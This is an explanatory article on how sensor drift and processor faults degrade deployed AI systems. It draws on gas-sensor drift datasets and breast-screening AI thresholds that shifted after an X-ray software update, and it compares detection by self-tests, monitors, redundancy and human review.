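# Sensor drift and hardware faults in deployed AI systems, and how self-tests, redundancy and human checks detect them

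## How sensors and processors go wrong, and how faults are detected

Many AI systems take their input from physical instruments, such as the camera on a car, a gas sensor in a factory or the X-ray detector used for mammograms, and all AI systems run on chips. Instruments age and get dirty, and chips wear out, so a model that passed its tests can later give wrong answers even though its software hasn't changed. Sensor drift is a gradual change in a sensor's output for the same physical input, caused by ageing, contamination or a change in the environment. Hardware faults in the processor tend to be more abrupt, and some last less than one clock cycle.

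Wrong answers from a learned system look much like right ones. Ordinary software with a serious fault often crashes or shows an error message. *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, contrasts this with a demand-forecasting model that keeps producing forecasts after they have become wildly inaccurate. Someone therefore has to build a separate way to detect such faults.

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error (a corroded contact, for example), an error as a wrong state inside the system, and a failure as the event in which the service that users receive becomes incorrect. A fault can lie dormant for a long time before it causes an error, and many errors never reach the output.

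A learned system is a function with many adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the outputs fit a set of examples, and developers then measure accuracy on examples they held back. This measurement estimates accuracy on inputs from the same source as those examples. It does not guarantee accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those used in training and testing, because training did not constrain the function's outputs for such inputs.

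A physical fault can take a system outside its tested conditions in two ways. A faulty sensor gives the model wrong input, while a faulty processor corrupts a weight or an intermediate sum, so the system no longer runs the tested calculation. A sensor fault is harder to detect when the false reading stays inside the tested range, because a check for unusual inputs will not flag it.

### Sensor faults

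*Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home devices, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running but reporting bad data. Shutdowns are usually easy to notice. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the actuator maker Moog, wrote equations for the other faults. Their paper, *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, describes each fault by what the sensor reports (Y) when the true value is X. The table follows their scheme but omits the small random error that every sensor has.

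| Fault | Reported value | One way it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Offset (bias) | Y = X + b, with b constant | A thermocouple comes partly loose from a hot surface and sits cooler than the surface |
| Drift | Y = X + b(t), with b changing over time | Long exposure to heat shifts a resistance thermometer, by up to several degrees a year |
| Changed gain | Y = a × X | A piezoelectric crystal separates from its mount and receives less of the stress |
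| Noise | Y = X + a random error far larger than normal | A strong stray magnetic field acts on a position sensor |
| Stuck value | Y = C, whatever X is | A connection drops and the receiver keeps repeating the last reading |
| Loss of signal | Y = 0 | A lead wire breaks away from the sensing element |

Any of these faults can also be intermittent, which Balaban and colleagues consider the hardest kind to track. In the published records they could find, offsets ranged from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value, with a median of 20%, and drifts reached 6% to 75% by the end of the record, with a median of 29%. These numbers are rough because they pool quite different sensors and few records of real sensor faults exist.

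Whether a fault matters depends on what the model computes from the signal. Adams, DeCollo and colleagues work through the two simplest cases in *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*. An offset b shifts a signal's mean by b but doesn't change its variance. Added random noise increases the variance but, on average, doesn't change the mean. So an offset can affect a model that uses only the mean of a vibration signal, but not one that uses only the variance. The researchers measured accuracy with faults in the training data and clean test data, so their results don't directly show how faults affect a deployed model. The effects on the mean and variance are the same in either dataset.

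A good test score apparently doesn't predict how well a model will cope with faults. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) took real measurements from an air-quality station, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and a set of freeway sensors. They corrupted the 96 hours of history that a forecasting model receives but kept the true future values as the target, so any extra error had to come from the simulated fault. They scored each model by dividing its squared error under a fault by its squared error on clean data, and took the worst result across eight fault types. On the freeway data, PatchTST had the lowest clean error of the seven models compared but the second-worst score. On the wind turbine data, two models had slightly lower clean error than a recurrent network, but the recurrent network had the lowest error under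 faults.

Windmann and colleagues also tried seven methods for making forecasters more robust, and none helped in every case. RevIN, a way of normalising the input, lowered the error on clean data for two datasets but worsened the degradation under faults on both. The faults were simulated one at a time and at standardised strengths, so the results can't be used to estimate how often real forecasters fail. They do show that a buyer can't judge fault tolerance from clean test results.

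### Processor faults

Rashid, Pattabiraman and Gopalakrishnan (2014), in *Characterizing the Impact of Intermittent Hardware Faults on Programs*, sort processor faults by their behaviour over time. A transient fault is a one-time event that usually lasts one clock cycle, and its main causes are strikes by alpha particles from the chip's packaging, cosmic rays and neutrons. A permanent fault is an irreversible defect that is always present at the same spot. An intermittent fault recurs unpredictably at the same spot, and only under extreme conditions such as high temperature or fluctuating supply voltage.

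Wear-out typically begins as an intermittent fault and may end as a permanent one. In one common ageing process, heat helps to break chemical bonds at the edge of a transistor's insulating layer, and the transistor then switches more slowly. Each step in a chip has to finish before the next tick of its clock. If a slow transistor switches too late, the next stage picks up the old value instead of the new one. At a lower temperature or a slightly higher voltage, the same transistor may switch in time and the chip then works correctly, which is why the fault is intermittent. Healthy chips can also make this kind of error. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on running image-generating models at lower power, describes how a reduced supply voltage lengthens the delays in a chip and a faster clock shortens the time available, with wrong results in both cases.

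Many hardware faults do no harm, and others cause obvious failures. Rashid and colleagues injected intermittent faults into a simulated processor running standard benchmark programs. Depending on the program, 41% to 63% of the faults caused a crash and 22% to 43% had no harmful effect. About 14% caused silent data corruption, a wrong result without any error signal. A crash is preferable to silent corruption because someone will investigate it. In conventional programs like these, a corrupted number may be a memory address, which can crash the program. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, and it can continue calculating with a corrupted number, so the share of faults that cause silent corruption is presumably larger there, though the experiment did not test this.

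Error-correcting codes store extra bits so that memory can detect and repair a flipped bit. They protect stored data but don't detect when a multiplication gives the wrong product. The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position in the number and on the number format. In a large training cluster, one chip that makes errors without reporting them can spoil work shared by thousands of others.

### Confidence as an alarm

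Most classifiers attach a probability to their answer, but treating a low probability as a warning can fail, as a small example shows. Suppose a classifier has one input x, a sensor reading that normally lies between 0 and 1. It computes a score z = 4x − 2 and reports the probability of "yes" as 1/(1 + e^−z). It answers "yes" if this probability is above 0.5 and "no" if it is below.

If the true reading is 0.3, then z = −0.8 and the probability of "yes" is 0.31, so the classifier correctly answers "no". If the sensor develops an offset of +0.4, the classifier receives 0.7 instead. Then z = +0.8 and the probability is 0.69, so it wrongly answers "yes". With an offset of +1.0, it receives 1.3, z is 3.2 and the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.96.

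The correct "no" and the first wrong "yes" both have a confidence of 0.69 (for the "no", 1 − 0.31), so no confidence cut-off can separate them. The second wrong answer is far more confident than the correct one, because each further 0.1 of offset adds 0.4 to z and so multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 1.5, without limit. An alarm for confidence below 0.6 would go off only while the offset was between roughly 0.1 and 0.3, where the reading crosses the boundary between "no" and "yes". As the sensor drifted, the alarm would sound for a while and then stop, and an operator might reasonably conclude that the problem had gone away. The alarm would also miss a loss of signal, because the input would then be 0 and the answer would be "no" with 88% confidence in every case.

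Large networks can behave the same way. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this in general for networks of ReLU units, common units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying almost any input by ever larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. The gap between the highest score and the others then keeps growing, and the confidence tends to 100%. (The proof assumes that no two classes have identical coefficients within a region, which a normally trained network will hardly ever violate.) Rescaling the probabilities or refusing to answer below a confidence threshold therefore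 won't catch these inputs.

The theorem does not apply directly to camera images because it needs inputs that can grow without bound, and pixel values can't. As a partial remedy for overconfidence, Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to give low confidence on noise, which also lowered their confidence on unrelated pictures. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one extra class, roughly "none of the above", keeps confidence in the real classes from growing without limit. Both methods deal with inputs far from the training data, but a wrong reading, such as 0.7 instead of 0.3, can still be close to that data.

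### Four defences

The most direct check is a self-test, which gives the device a known input and compares its response with the expected one. For example, a thermometer can be placed in melting ice, or a chip can multiply two numbers whose product is known. If the response is off by a steady amount, calibration can correct it. Domajnko (2024), in *A review of fault types and analytical and hardware redundancy*, recommends regular calibration especially against drift, because drift is hard to notice at the start. A known input also helps to locate the fault. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) includes a hypothetical case in which a model's error rate gradually rises after a sensor is replaced, as if the model had become outdated. Recalibration shows that the new sensor adds an offset, and correcting it returns the errors to their old level without any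 change to the model, so retraining would have been the wrong repair. A self-test covers only the moment and conditions of the test, so it may well miss an intermittent fault. Rashid and colleagues point out that most methods for diagnosing hardware assume an error that can be reproduced on demand.

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the system while it works. It can rarely check the system's answers against the correct ones, because those are often not available at the time, as the literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes. Instead, it usually watches for a shift in the inputs or outputs. For machinery, engineers can use a more precise method. They predict from a mathematical model what a sensor should read, and raise an alarm when the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold. But a large difference can mean a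 broken sensor or a broken machine, and in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024) regard telling the two apart as the most significant challenge in the field. Small faults are also hard. When Balaban and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise simulated sensor faults on an actuator, it missed slow drifts more often than fast ones, and it detected but could not identify up to 16% of the slowest drifts.

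Monitors also go out of date, which can make them miss faults or raise false alarms. In one simulated robot task from *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), the robot's fingers had worn in a way that did not show in the camera image. A fixed monitor's score peaked at 0.71, below the alarm threshold of 0.73, so it never gave an alarm, while a monitor that kept learning after deployment gave one after 3.5 seconds. The researchers chose this episode as an illustration and say that it isn't typical. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a learned anomaly detector for an industrial testbed raised more false alarms on later recordings. The paper's possible explanations include worn equipment, ageing sensors and even recalibration, the standard remedy for drift.

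**Redundancy with voting.** With two sensors for the same quantity, a disagreement reveals that one of them is wrong but not which. With three, a rule such as the majority or the median can pick a value and carry on. Suppose that each sensor is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if at least two are wrong. There are three possible pairs, and each pair is wrong while the third sensor is right with probability q²(1 − q). All three are wrong with probability q³. The total is 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³. For q = 0.001 that is about 3 in a million, against 1 in 1,000 for a single sensor. (The formula is slightly pessimistic about the median, because two sensors that fail in opposite directions leave the healthy one in the middle.)

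That result depends almost entirely on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures have a common cause that disables all three at once, such as the same fog, the same power supply or the same flaw in a production batch. These shared failures alone have a probability of 0.0001. The remaining independent failures add only about 2.4 in a million, so the vote now fails about once in 10,000 times, some 34 times as often as before. Adding a fourth and a fifth sensor of the same make would barely help, because they would not reduce the shared failures. Common causes can also make all the sensors agree on a wrong value, which is the hardest failure to detect by voting. Sensors of one type that age in the same air can drift together this way.

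Redundancy also adds expense, bulk and weight. Balaban and colleagues report that aerospace engineers use up to four copies of a sensor, but a sensor failure still led to an aborted space-shuttle take-off. Once a fault is detected, the outcome depends on the fallback, which is the simpler system, safe action or person that takes over.

Periodic human checks bring in information that the device doesn't have. A technician can measure a reference object, a specialist can review a sample of the outputs, and somebody can compare last quarter's predictions with what happened. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish maintenance from fault tolerance by the involvement of an outside agent, such as a repairer with test equipment. For medical diagnosis, Hein and colleagues wanted an input far from the training data to prompt a doctor to look at the case.

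If a system is inspected once a year and a fault is equally likely to begin on any day, the fault will go undetected for six months on average. At 1,000 cases a day, the system will process about 180,000 cases in that time. Reviewing a sample of outputs more often shortens the delay, but the sample has to be large. If a drifting sensor raises the error rate from 5% to 7%, a specialist reviewing 200 outputs would expect to find 14 mistakes instead of 10, but chance alone moves that count by about 3 either way. The change stands out clearly from chance only at around 2,000 reviewed outputs, where the specialist would expect 140 mistakes instead of 100.

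## Gas sensors that drifted over three years

Metal-oxide gas sensors are small, cheap devices used in air-quality monitors and industrial alarms. The sensing part is a layer of semiconductor, often tin dioxide, on a heater that usually keeps it at 200–500 °C, according to *Correction Model for Metal Oxide Sensor Drift*. At that temperature, oxygen from the air bonds to the surface and draws electrons out of the layer, as *Practical Use of Metal Oxide Semiconductor Gas Sensors* describes. This raises the layer's resistance, which is the only thing the electronics measure. When a gas such as ethanol reacts with the bonded oxygen, the electrons return to the layer and its resistance falls.

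Many gases affect a sensor in similar ways, so one sensor's reading can't distinguish a little of one gas from a lot of another. An electronic nose therefore combines different types of sensors with a classifier that identifies gases from the pattern of responses. Suppose that gas P affects sensor A twice as strongly as sensor B, while gas Q affects B twice as strongly as A. The ratio of the two responses then identifies the gas at any concentration. If A ages and loses three quarters of its sensitivity, P will affect A only half as strongly as B. This matches Q's pattern, so the classifier will misidentify P as Q.

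A gas sensor's sensitivity can change for several reasons. *Metal oxide semiconducting nanomaterials for air quality gas sensors* attributes drift mainly to bonded oxygen that slowly spreads into the crystal, and adds that the crystal grains can grow with use. Poisoning also makes the surface gradually less accessible to gas, according to *Self-Test Procedures for Gas Sensors Embedded in Microreactor Systems*. *Metal Oxide Gas Sensors* reports that moisture lowers both the sensor's resistance in clean air and its sensitivity.

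Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, call drift from ageing and poisoning first-order, and drift from changing temperature and humidity second-order. The difference matters for repairs because a thermometer and a humidity sensor can directly measure the causes of second-order drift, but a user has no comparable instrument for the residue on a sensor's surface.

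### The same 16 sensors for 36 months

The best-known measurements of this drift come from the University of California San Diego. In *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, Vergara, Vembu and colleagues (2012) used one array of 16 commercial sensors, four of each of four types, with a computer-controlled gas supply. Each measurement consisted of 50 seconds of dry air, then 100 seconds of air containing one gas, then 200 seconds of clean air (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015, *Chemical gas sensor array dataset*). The six gases were ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene, at 5 to 1,000 parts per million. The laboratory collected 13,910 measurements over 36 months.

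The classifier receives eight numbers per sensor, or 128 in all. Two of them describe how far the resistance moved. The other six describe how quickly it rose and fell, and come from a running average of the changes between successive readings x:

y[k] = (1 − α) · y[k−1] + α · (x[k] − x[k−1])

The researchers recorded the highest y while the signal rose and the lowest y while it fell, for α = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. A smaller α averages over a longer time. Drift can shift a measurement relative to the examples along 128 dimensions at once.

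The dataset's two official pages give different start dates. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) gives January 2007 to February 2011, and the repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations* (2013) gives January 2008 to February 2011. Both give the length as 36 months. Starting in 2008 makes 38 calendar months and starting in 2007 makes 50, so 2008 is almost certainly right. The 2007 date still appears, for example in *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation* (2024).

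The laboratory divided the data chronologically into ten batches. Five months without measurements separate batches 9 and 10, and *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) describes this gap as a deliberate way to contaminate the sensors. *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Two-Dimensional Classifier Ensemble* explains that the sensors were below their operating temperature during the gap, so foreign substances could attach irreversibly to the sensing layers. Batch 10 therefore tests recovery from severe contamination as well as ordinary ageing.

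The gases are easy to tell apart within a single batch. The 2012 UCI page lists accuracies of 98.9% to 100% for each of the first nine batches when a support vector machine (SVM, a standard type of classifier) learned from nine tenths of a batch and classified the rest. The table shows how well an SVM classified the later batches after learning only from the 445 measurements of batch 1, made in the first two months. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (Zhang and Zhang, 2015) reports these SVM results from a 2014 paper by Liu, Li and colleagues. The column for 20 labelled samples shows results for a remedy described below. The last column shows the score for always naming the most common gas in the batch.

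| Batch | Months | Measurements | SVM trained on batch 1 (% correct) | Batch 1 plus 20 labelled samples from the tested batch (% correct) | Always naming the commonest gas (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 4, 8–10 | 1,244 | 74.4 | 87.6 | 42.8 |
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 61.0 | 96.5 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 14, 15 | 161 | 50.9 | 82.6 | 39.8 |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 18.3 | 81.5 | 32.0 |
| 6 | 17–20 | 2,300 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 26.3 |
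| 7 | 21 | 3,613 | 28.8 | 71.9 | 20.6 |
| 8 | 22, 23 | 294 | 20.1 | 78.1 | 48.6 |
| 9 | 24, 30 | 470 | 34.3 | 87.0 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 36 | 3,600 | 34.5 | 57.4 | 16.7 |
| Mean | | | 38.9 | 80.8 | 31.0 |
| Source | UCI Machine Learning Repository | UCI Machine Learning Repository | Zhang and Zhang, from Liu, Li and colleagues | Zhang and Zhang | Calculated from the UCI counts |

By month 16, the SVM did worse than always guessing ammonia. Its accuracy doesn't fall steadily with age, partly because the mix of gases changes from batch to batch (batches 3 to 5 contain no toluene). The table is therefore a poor guide to how fast such sensors age in general.

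Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, trained a small neural network on batch 1 and tested it on the last 30% of each later batch. Its mean accuracy was 38.7%, close to the SVM's 38.9%. The close match is probably a coincidence, since the test samples differ, but both classifiers misclassified most of their test samples.

### Correcting for drift, and who supplies the labels

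If drift followed a known law, as it does in some analog chips, a formula could remove much of it. Researchers disagree on whether drift in gas sensors is regular enough for this. *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose* describes the reported drifts as usually systematic, but its example of successful compensation covers only up to twenty days in synthetic air. Zhang and Zhang consider the drift too irregular to correct sensor by sensor. Like most researchers who use this dataset, they adapt the classifier instead. This usually requires new labelled samples, so somebody has to establish which gas was present.

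Vergara and colleagues proposed a weighted ensemble of classifiers. After each period, the system trains a new classifier on only that period's labelled measurements. It then tests every classifier on the newest labelled period and uses each one's accuracy as its weight. To identify an unknown sample, it adds up the weights of the classifiers that predict each gas and chooses the gas with the largest total. If classifiers with accuracies of 50% and 70% predict ethanol and one with 90% predicts acetone, the system chooses ethanol, by 1.2 to 0.9.

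Two outdated classifiers can therefore outvote a current one. *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Two-Dimensional Classifier Ensemble* reports that a classifier's weight falls rapidly as its training data age, which makes this less likely. Part of that fall may come from the scoring method, which tests the newest classifier on the same data used to train it.

The ensemble needs a label for every measurement in every training period, which adds up to 10,310 labelled measurements by batch 10. Its mean accuracy over batches 2 to 10 was 80.0%, according to Zhang and Zhang, and it reached 65% on the contaminated batch 10. These figures can't be compared with the SVM column in the table, because that SVM used only the 445 labels from batch 1.

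*Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019) provides a fairer comparison for batch 3, with results for methods that all learned from batches 1 and 2. The ensemble scored 87.8%, and an ordinary neural network without drift correction scored 98.6%. In Zhang and Zhang's results, an SVM trained on batch 2 alone also reached 87.8%. For this batch, the choice of classifier mattered far more than using an ensemble.

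Adaptation with reference samples needs far fewer labels. In the method behind the table's 20-sample column, Zhang and Zhang start with the labelled data from batch 1. For each later batch, a program picks 20 samples that lie as far apart as possible, somebody labels them, and the classifier is then fitted to the old and new samples together. The fit makes this sum as small as possible:

½ · (sum of the squared weights) + ½ · 0.01 · (squared errors on old samples) + ½ · 10 · (squared errors on new samples)

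The first term discourages extreme weights. The other two make an error on a new sample count 1,000 times as much as an equal error on an old one. Together, the 20 new samples count for 20 × 10 = 200, against 445 × 0.01 = 4.45 for all of batch 1. This emphasis seems essential. When Zhang and Zhang added labelled samples to the old ones and trained the same type of network in the usual way, its mean accuracy was 57.9%, against 80.8% with the extra emphasis.

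With 30 labelled samples per batch, mean accuracy rose to 87.0%, but accuracy on batch 10 was 53.6%, slightly lower than with 20 samples. A variant with 50 samples reached a mean of 91.9%. That last figure is hard to interpret because the paper's printed settings give the labelled samples a weight of 0.001 and agreement with the old classifier a weight of 100. Those settings would produce little more than a copy of the old classifier, so they may be a misprint.

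Twenty reference measurements take about two hours, at 350 seconds each, if a technician has the gases in cylinders. But in this experiment the program chose its 20 samples from the whole batch after the batch was complete. A user in the field would have to find out afterwards which gases those samples had contained, and the correction would come too late for the answers already given.

The test by Kim and colleagues is closer to real use because they took labelled samples only from the first 70% of each batch and measured accuracy on the remaining 30%. Although they labelled a fifth of every batch (720 samples in batch 10), their method raised mean accuracy only from 38.7% to 47.9%. An older method with the same labels reached 49.5%. The models differ from Zhang and Zhang's, so the order of the samples can't explain the whole gap between the two papers' results. Kim and colleagues also ran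 only five repetitions, too few for their statistical test to reach the usual 5% significance level. Still, a buyer should ask whether the reference samples in a published test came before the samples the system had to classify.

The most recent proposal, *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (Dong, Li and Yajima, 2026), describes a system that adapts without new labels. It uses a network modelled on the brain's system for smell, whose units exchange short pulses. The system first learns from labelled data, then makes a small update with each new sample. The network strengthens or weakens connections according to the timing of the pulses, a second network picks the most strongly supported gas, and the system adjusts itself as if that answer were correct. It then reports the gas and moves on to the next sample without storing a batch.

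In their simulations, Dong and colleagues gave the system 50 labelled samples (ten of each of five odours), then ran it through 40 further stages of drift without labels. The system did better than versions without the first network or without continuous learning. The evidence from the real 2012 data is weaker because the paper reports only the best-recognised gas for each method, in a chart without printed numbers. A system that always recognised ethanol and failed on the other five gases would score 100% on that measure, so the result can't be compared with the overall accuracies above.

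A classifier that learns from its own answers can also reinforce its mistakes. If drift has already moved acetone readings into ethanol's region, the classifier will label acetone as ethanol and then train on those wrong labels. Kim and colleagues tried a different form of self-labelling on the 2012 data, training their network on its own predictions when they had at least 70% confidence. Mean accuracy was 37.5%, slightly below the 38.7% without any correction. This result doesn't refute the pulse-based method, which works differently, but it shows that confident predictions can be poor substitutes for true labels.

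### Why agreement between identical sensors proves little

Since the San Diego array contained four copies of each sensor type, it might seem that the copies could check one another. That works for a fault in one copy, such as a broken heater. Ageing is harder to catch, because the copies consist of the same material, run at the same temperature and sit in the same air. Suppose that copy number i should read X but reads

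Yᵢ = X + b(t) + eᵢ(t)

where b(t) is the drift that all copies share and eᵢ(t) is the error of that copy alone. The difference between two copies is Y₁ − Y₂ = e₁ − e₂, so the shared drift cancels out. If four copies that should read 100 read 79, 80, 80 and 81, they agree to within about 1% of the true value, and yet all of them are roughly 20% too low. The median is 80, so voting doesn't help against this slow common-cause failure either.

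Some indirect evidence comes from a second San Diego dataset, which Vergara and other colleagues published in 2013. They placed nine boards with eight sensors each in a wind tunnel. In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021), Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues found that the boards near the centre line, where they expected the most gas, had drifted most over 16 months. They suggest that exposure to the gases may have caused the drift. If so, identical sensors in the same air stream should drift in the same direction, but they didn't measure how closely the drift of neighbouring copies matched.

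Adding sensors of other types doesn't solve the problem by itself. They may well drift at different rates, which changes their relative responses, but an electronic nose recognises a different gas by the same kind of change. Only a known input, in this case a sample of known gas, can distinguish drift from a change of gas.

### A benchmark in which drift revealed the answer

Drift also affected the wind-tunnel data, which many researchers used to compare classifiers. The data consist of 18,000 recordings, each 260 seconds long, of ten gases, with the gas released after 20 seconds. Dennler and colleagues found from the recording times in the file names that the laboratory had measured the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart. The sensors' resistance in clean air had drifted between blocks, so it roughly indicated the recording date, which largely determined which gas was measured.

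To see how much this revealed, they trained a classifier on the first tenth of a second of each recording, about 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel. It identified the gas correctly in 94.3% of cases, compared with about 10% for guessing. They had followed the common practice of splitting the recordings at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so most test recordings had neighbours from the same block in the training data.

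A standard precaution is to subtract each sensor's starting value. This removed the clue at the start of the recording, but five seconds later, still before the release, the classifier again did clearly better than chance. The sensors also drifted within each recording, and the form of this short-term drift differed between blocks.

Dennler and colleagues then looked for the part of the data least affected by drift. They kept three gases recorded close together in time, left out the sensor type that drifted most and chose a board with relatively little drift. After they subtracted the starting value, the classifier's accuracy stayed near the 33% expected from guessing until the gas was released, then rose to slightly above 60%. On the full data, the same type of classifier had distinguished ten gases with nearly 100% accuracy. The chosen board may explain part of the difference, because it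 stood to the side of the gas stream and probably received less gas.

The finding weakens the accuracy claims in 17 publications that used the recordings to test gas recognition, or 18 by the count in the 2022 journal version. It also casts doubt on algorithm rankings based on those claims, since a method could rank higher by picking up drift more effectively. It doesn't affect studies that used the same recordings to estimate the distance to a gas source, because they didn't try to identify the gas.

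The poor results on later batches of the 2012 dataset also remain valid, because the classifiers were trained on some months and tested on others, so drift could hardly have revealed which gas was present. The near-perfect scores within single batches are less reliable. Fonollosa and colleagues write that the laboratory injected the gases in random order, which would prevent drift from revealing the gas, but the original description of the wind-tunnel experiment also mentioned a random order. Outsiders can't repeat the test in the same form because, as Wörner and colleagues point out, the 2012 dataset contains computed features but no raw recordings.

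For future datasets, Dennler and colleagues recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals and presenting the gases in random order. Wörner and colleagues followed this advice only in part. They measured all their substances on each of 39 days over a year, so a classifier can't use slow drift to tell the substances apart. But they kept the same order every day, so a classifier could still learn the drift within a day. They published the raw recordings with the time of every reading, so others can check for this.

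## Breast-screening AI after a change to the X-ray machine

Breast-screening programmes use mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, to look for cancer in women without symptoms. They recall women with suspicious images for further tests. Several companies sell AI programs that read the usual four images, two of each breast, and score the examination for signs of cancer. The X-ray machine is the AI program's sensor. Unlike a gas sensor, it contains image-processing software, so an update can suddenly change its images.

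### From an X-ray to a recall

X-rays pass through the breast to a flat detector, which measures how much radiation arrives at each point. Dense tissue and tiny calcium deposits absorb more radiation than fat, so they appear brighter in the finished image. Before a radiologist sees the image, software adjusts its contrast and sharpens it. This processing differs between manufacturers. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* shows sample images from four manufacturers, which range from a strong emphasis on sharp features to a strong emphasis on soft ones.

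*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes how one program, Transpara, scores an examination. Transpara first evens out differences in image intensity between manufacturers. Neural networks then look for calcium deposits and soft-tissue lesions, and the program combines their findings and scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100. The examination's overall score, from 1 to 10, depends on the most suspicious finding, so it can rise if new processing makes a single harmless speck look more suspicious.

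The program flags an examination for recall if its score reaches a threshold. Because few women have cancer, the threshold has to be far above the average score, where a small shift in the scores has a large effect on how many women are flagged. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of women. If a new machine adds 0.6 to every score, the same threshold flags 14.8%, and if it subtracts 0.6, only 1.2%. The upward shift mostly produces false alarms, while the downward shift makes the program miss cancers.

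An ageing detector can shift the AI's scores by recording a weaker or noisier signal, and a replacement may have a different resolution. Engineers correct for part of the ageing by exposing the detector to a uniform beam and rescaling each pixel until the image is even. The studies below compare software versions and machine models, so they don't show how much gradual ageing matters.

### A software update in Scotland

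The clearest evidence comes from the breast-screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland. Researchers there tested Mia, a commercial program from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 examinations carried out from April 2016 to March 2019. Kheiron ran the program without seeing the diagnoses, and academic researchers calculated the results, though two of the study's authors worked for the company. Mia's results did not affect the women's care.

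Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. At the preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked the examinations well, and would score a woman with cancer higher than a woman without it about 95% of the time. The preset threshold was far too low for images from the five X-ray machines, which were all Hologic Selenia Dimensions units, a model on which nobody had evaluated Mia before.

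Kheiron then used about 16,000 examinations, many of them without a confirmed outcome, to choose a new threshold, 0.2938. The researchers noticed that at this threshold Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the machines, each on a different date. Information stored with the images showed that the jumps coincided with an update of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8.3% to 13.2% before the update and 23.8% to 38.6% after it. Mia itself had not changed, and the staggered dates make it unlikely that a change in the local population caused the jumps.

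The radiologists' results hardly changed. First readers, who examine the images before anyone else, recalled between 3.8% and 6.9% of women each month before the update and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it. They detected 85.4% of cancers before the update and 87.9% after it. The update included several image enhancements, but the researchers did not establish which ones raised Mia's scores.

Kheiron finally set two thresholds, 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. The table shows the results on 45,444 examinations that were not used to choose the thresholds.

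| Reader | Women recalled | Recall rate | Cancers detected, out of 303 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, separate thresholds for each software version | 5,896 | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 2,446 | 5.4% | 261 |

The new thresholds led to 16,033 fewer recalls but 21 more missed cancers. Mia's recall rate was still above the UK limit of 9%, although that limit applies to the joint decision of two readers and an arbitrator, and Kheiron recommends using Mia alongside human readers.

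Choosing a threshold requires data on many confirmed cancers. Kheiron's data included 200, and the researchers had to supply another 35 because the updated machines had imaged too few. The Grampian service found 450 cancers in three years, so it would need about 16 months to collect 200, far longer than it takes to recalibrate a gas sensor with reference samples. The researchers suggest using national datasets because many screening centres would struggle to gather enough cases or would lack the expertise to adjust a threshold.

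### Monitoring in London and low scores in Switzerland

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team that included Google researchers monitored Google's screening program at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024. The program read 9,266 new examinations, but its results did not influence any decisions. The team had used older images, mostly from 2016, to set the program's initial thresholds.

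After about two weeks, the program was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team wanted the program to recall at most two percentage points more than the first reader, so the team raised the thresholds. The program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the first readers recalled 4.7% at both services. The first service just met the target, and the second missed it by more than three points.

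The X-ray machines probably contributed to the high initial rates. In the team's older data, the program recalled 10.9% of women examined on the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Grampian, compared with 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of women had changed. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how much each factor contributed.

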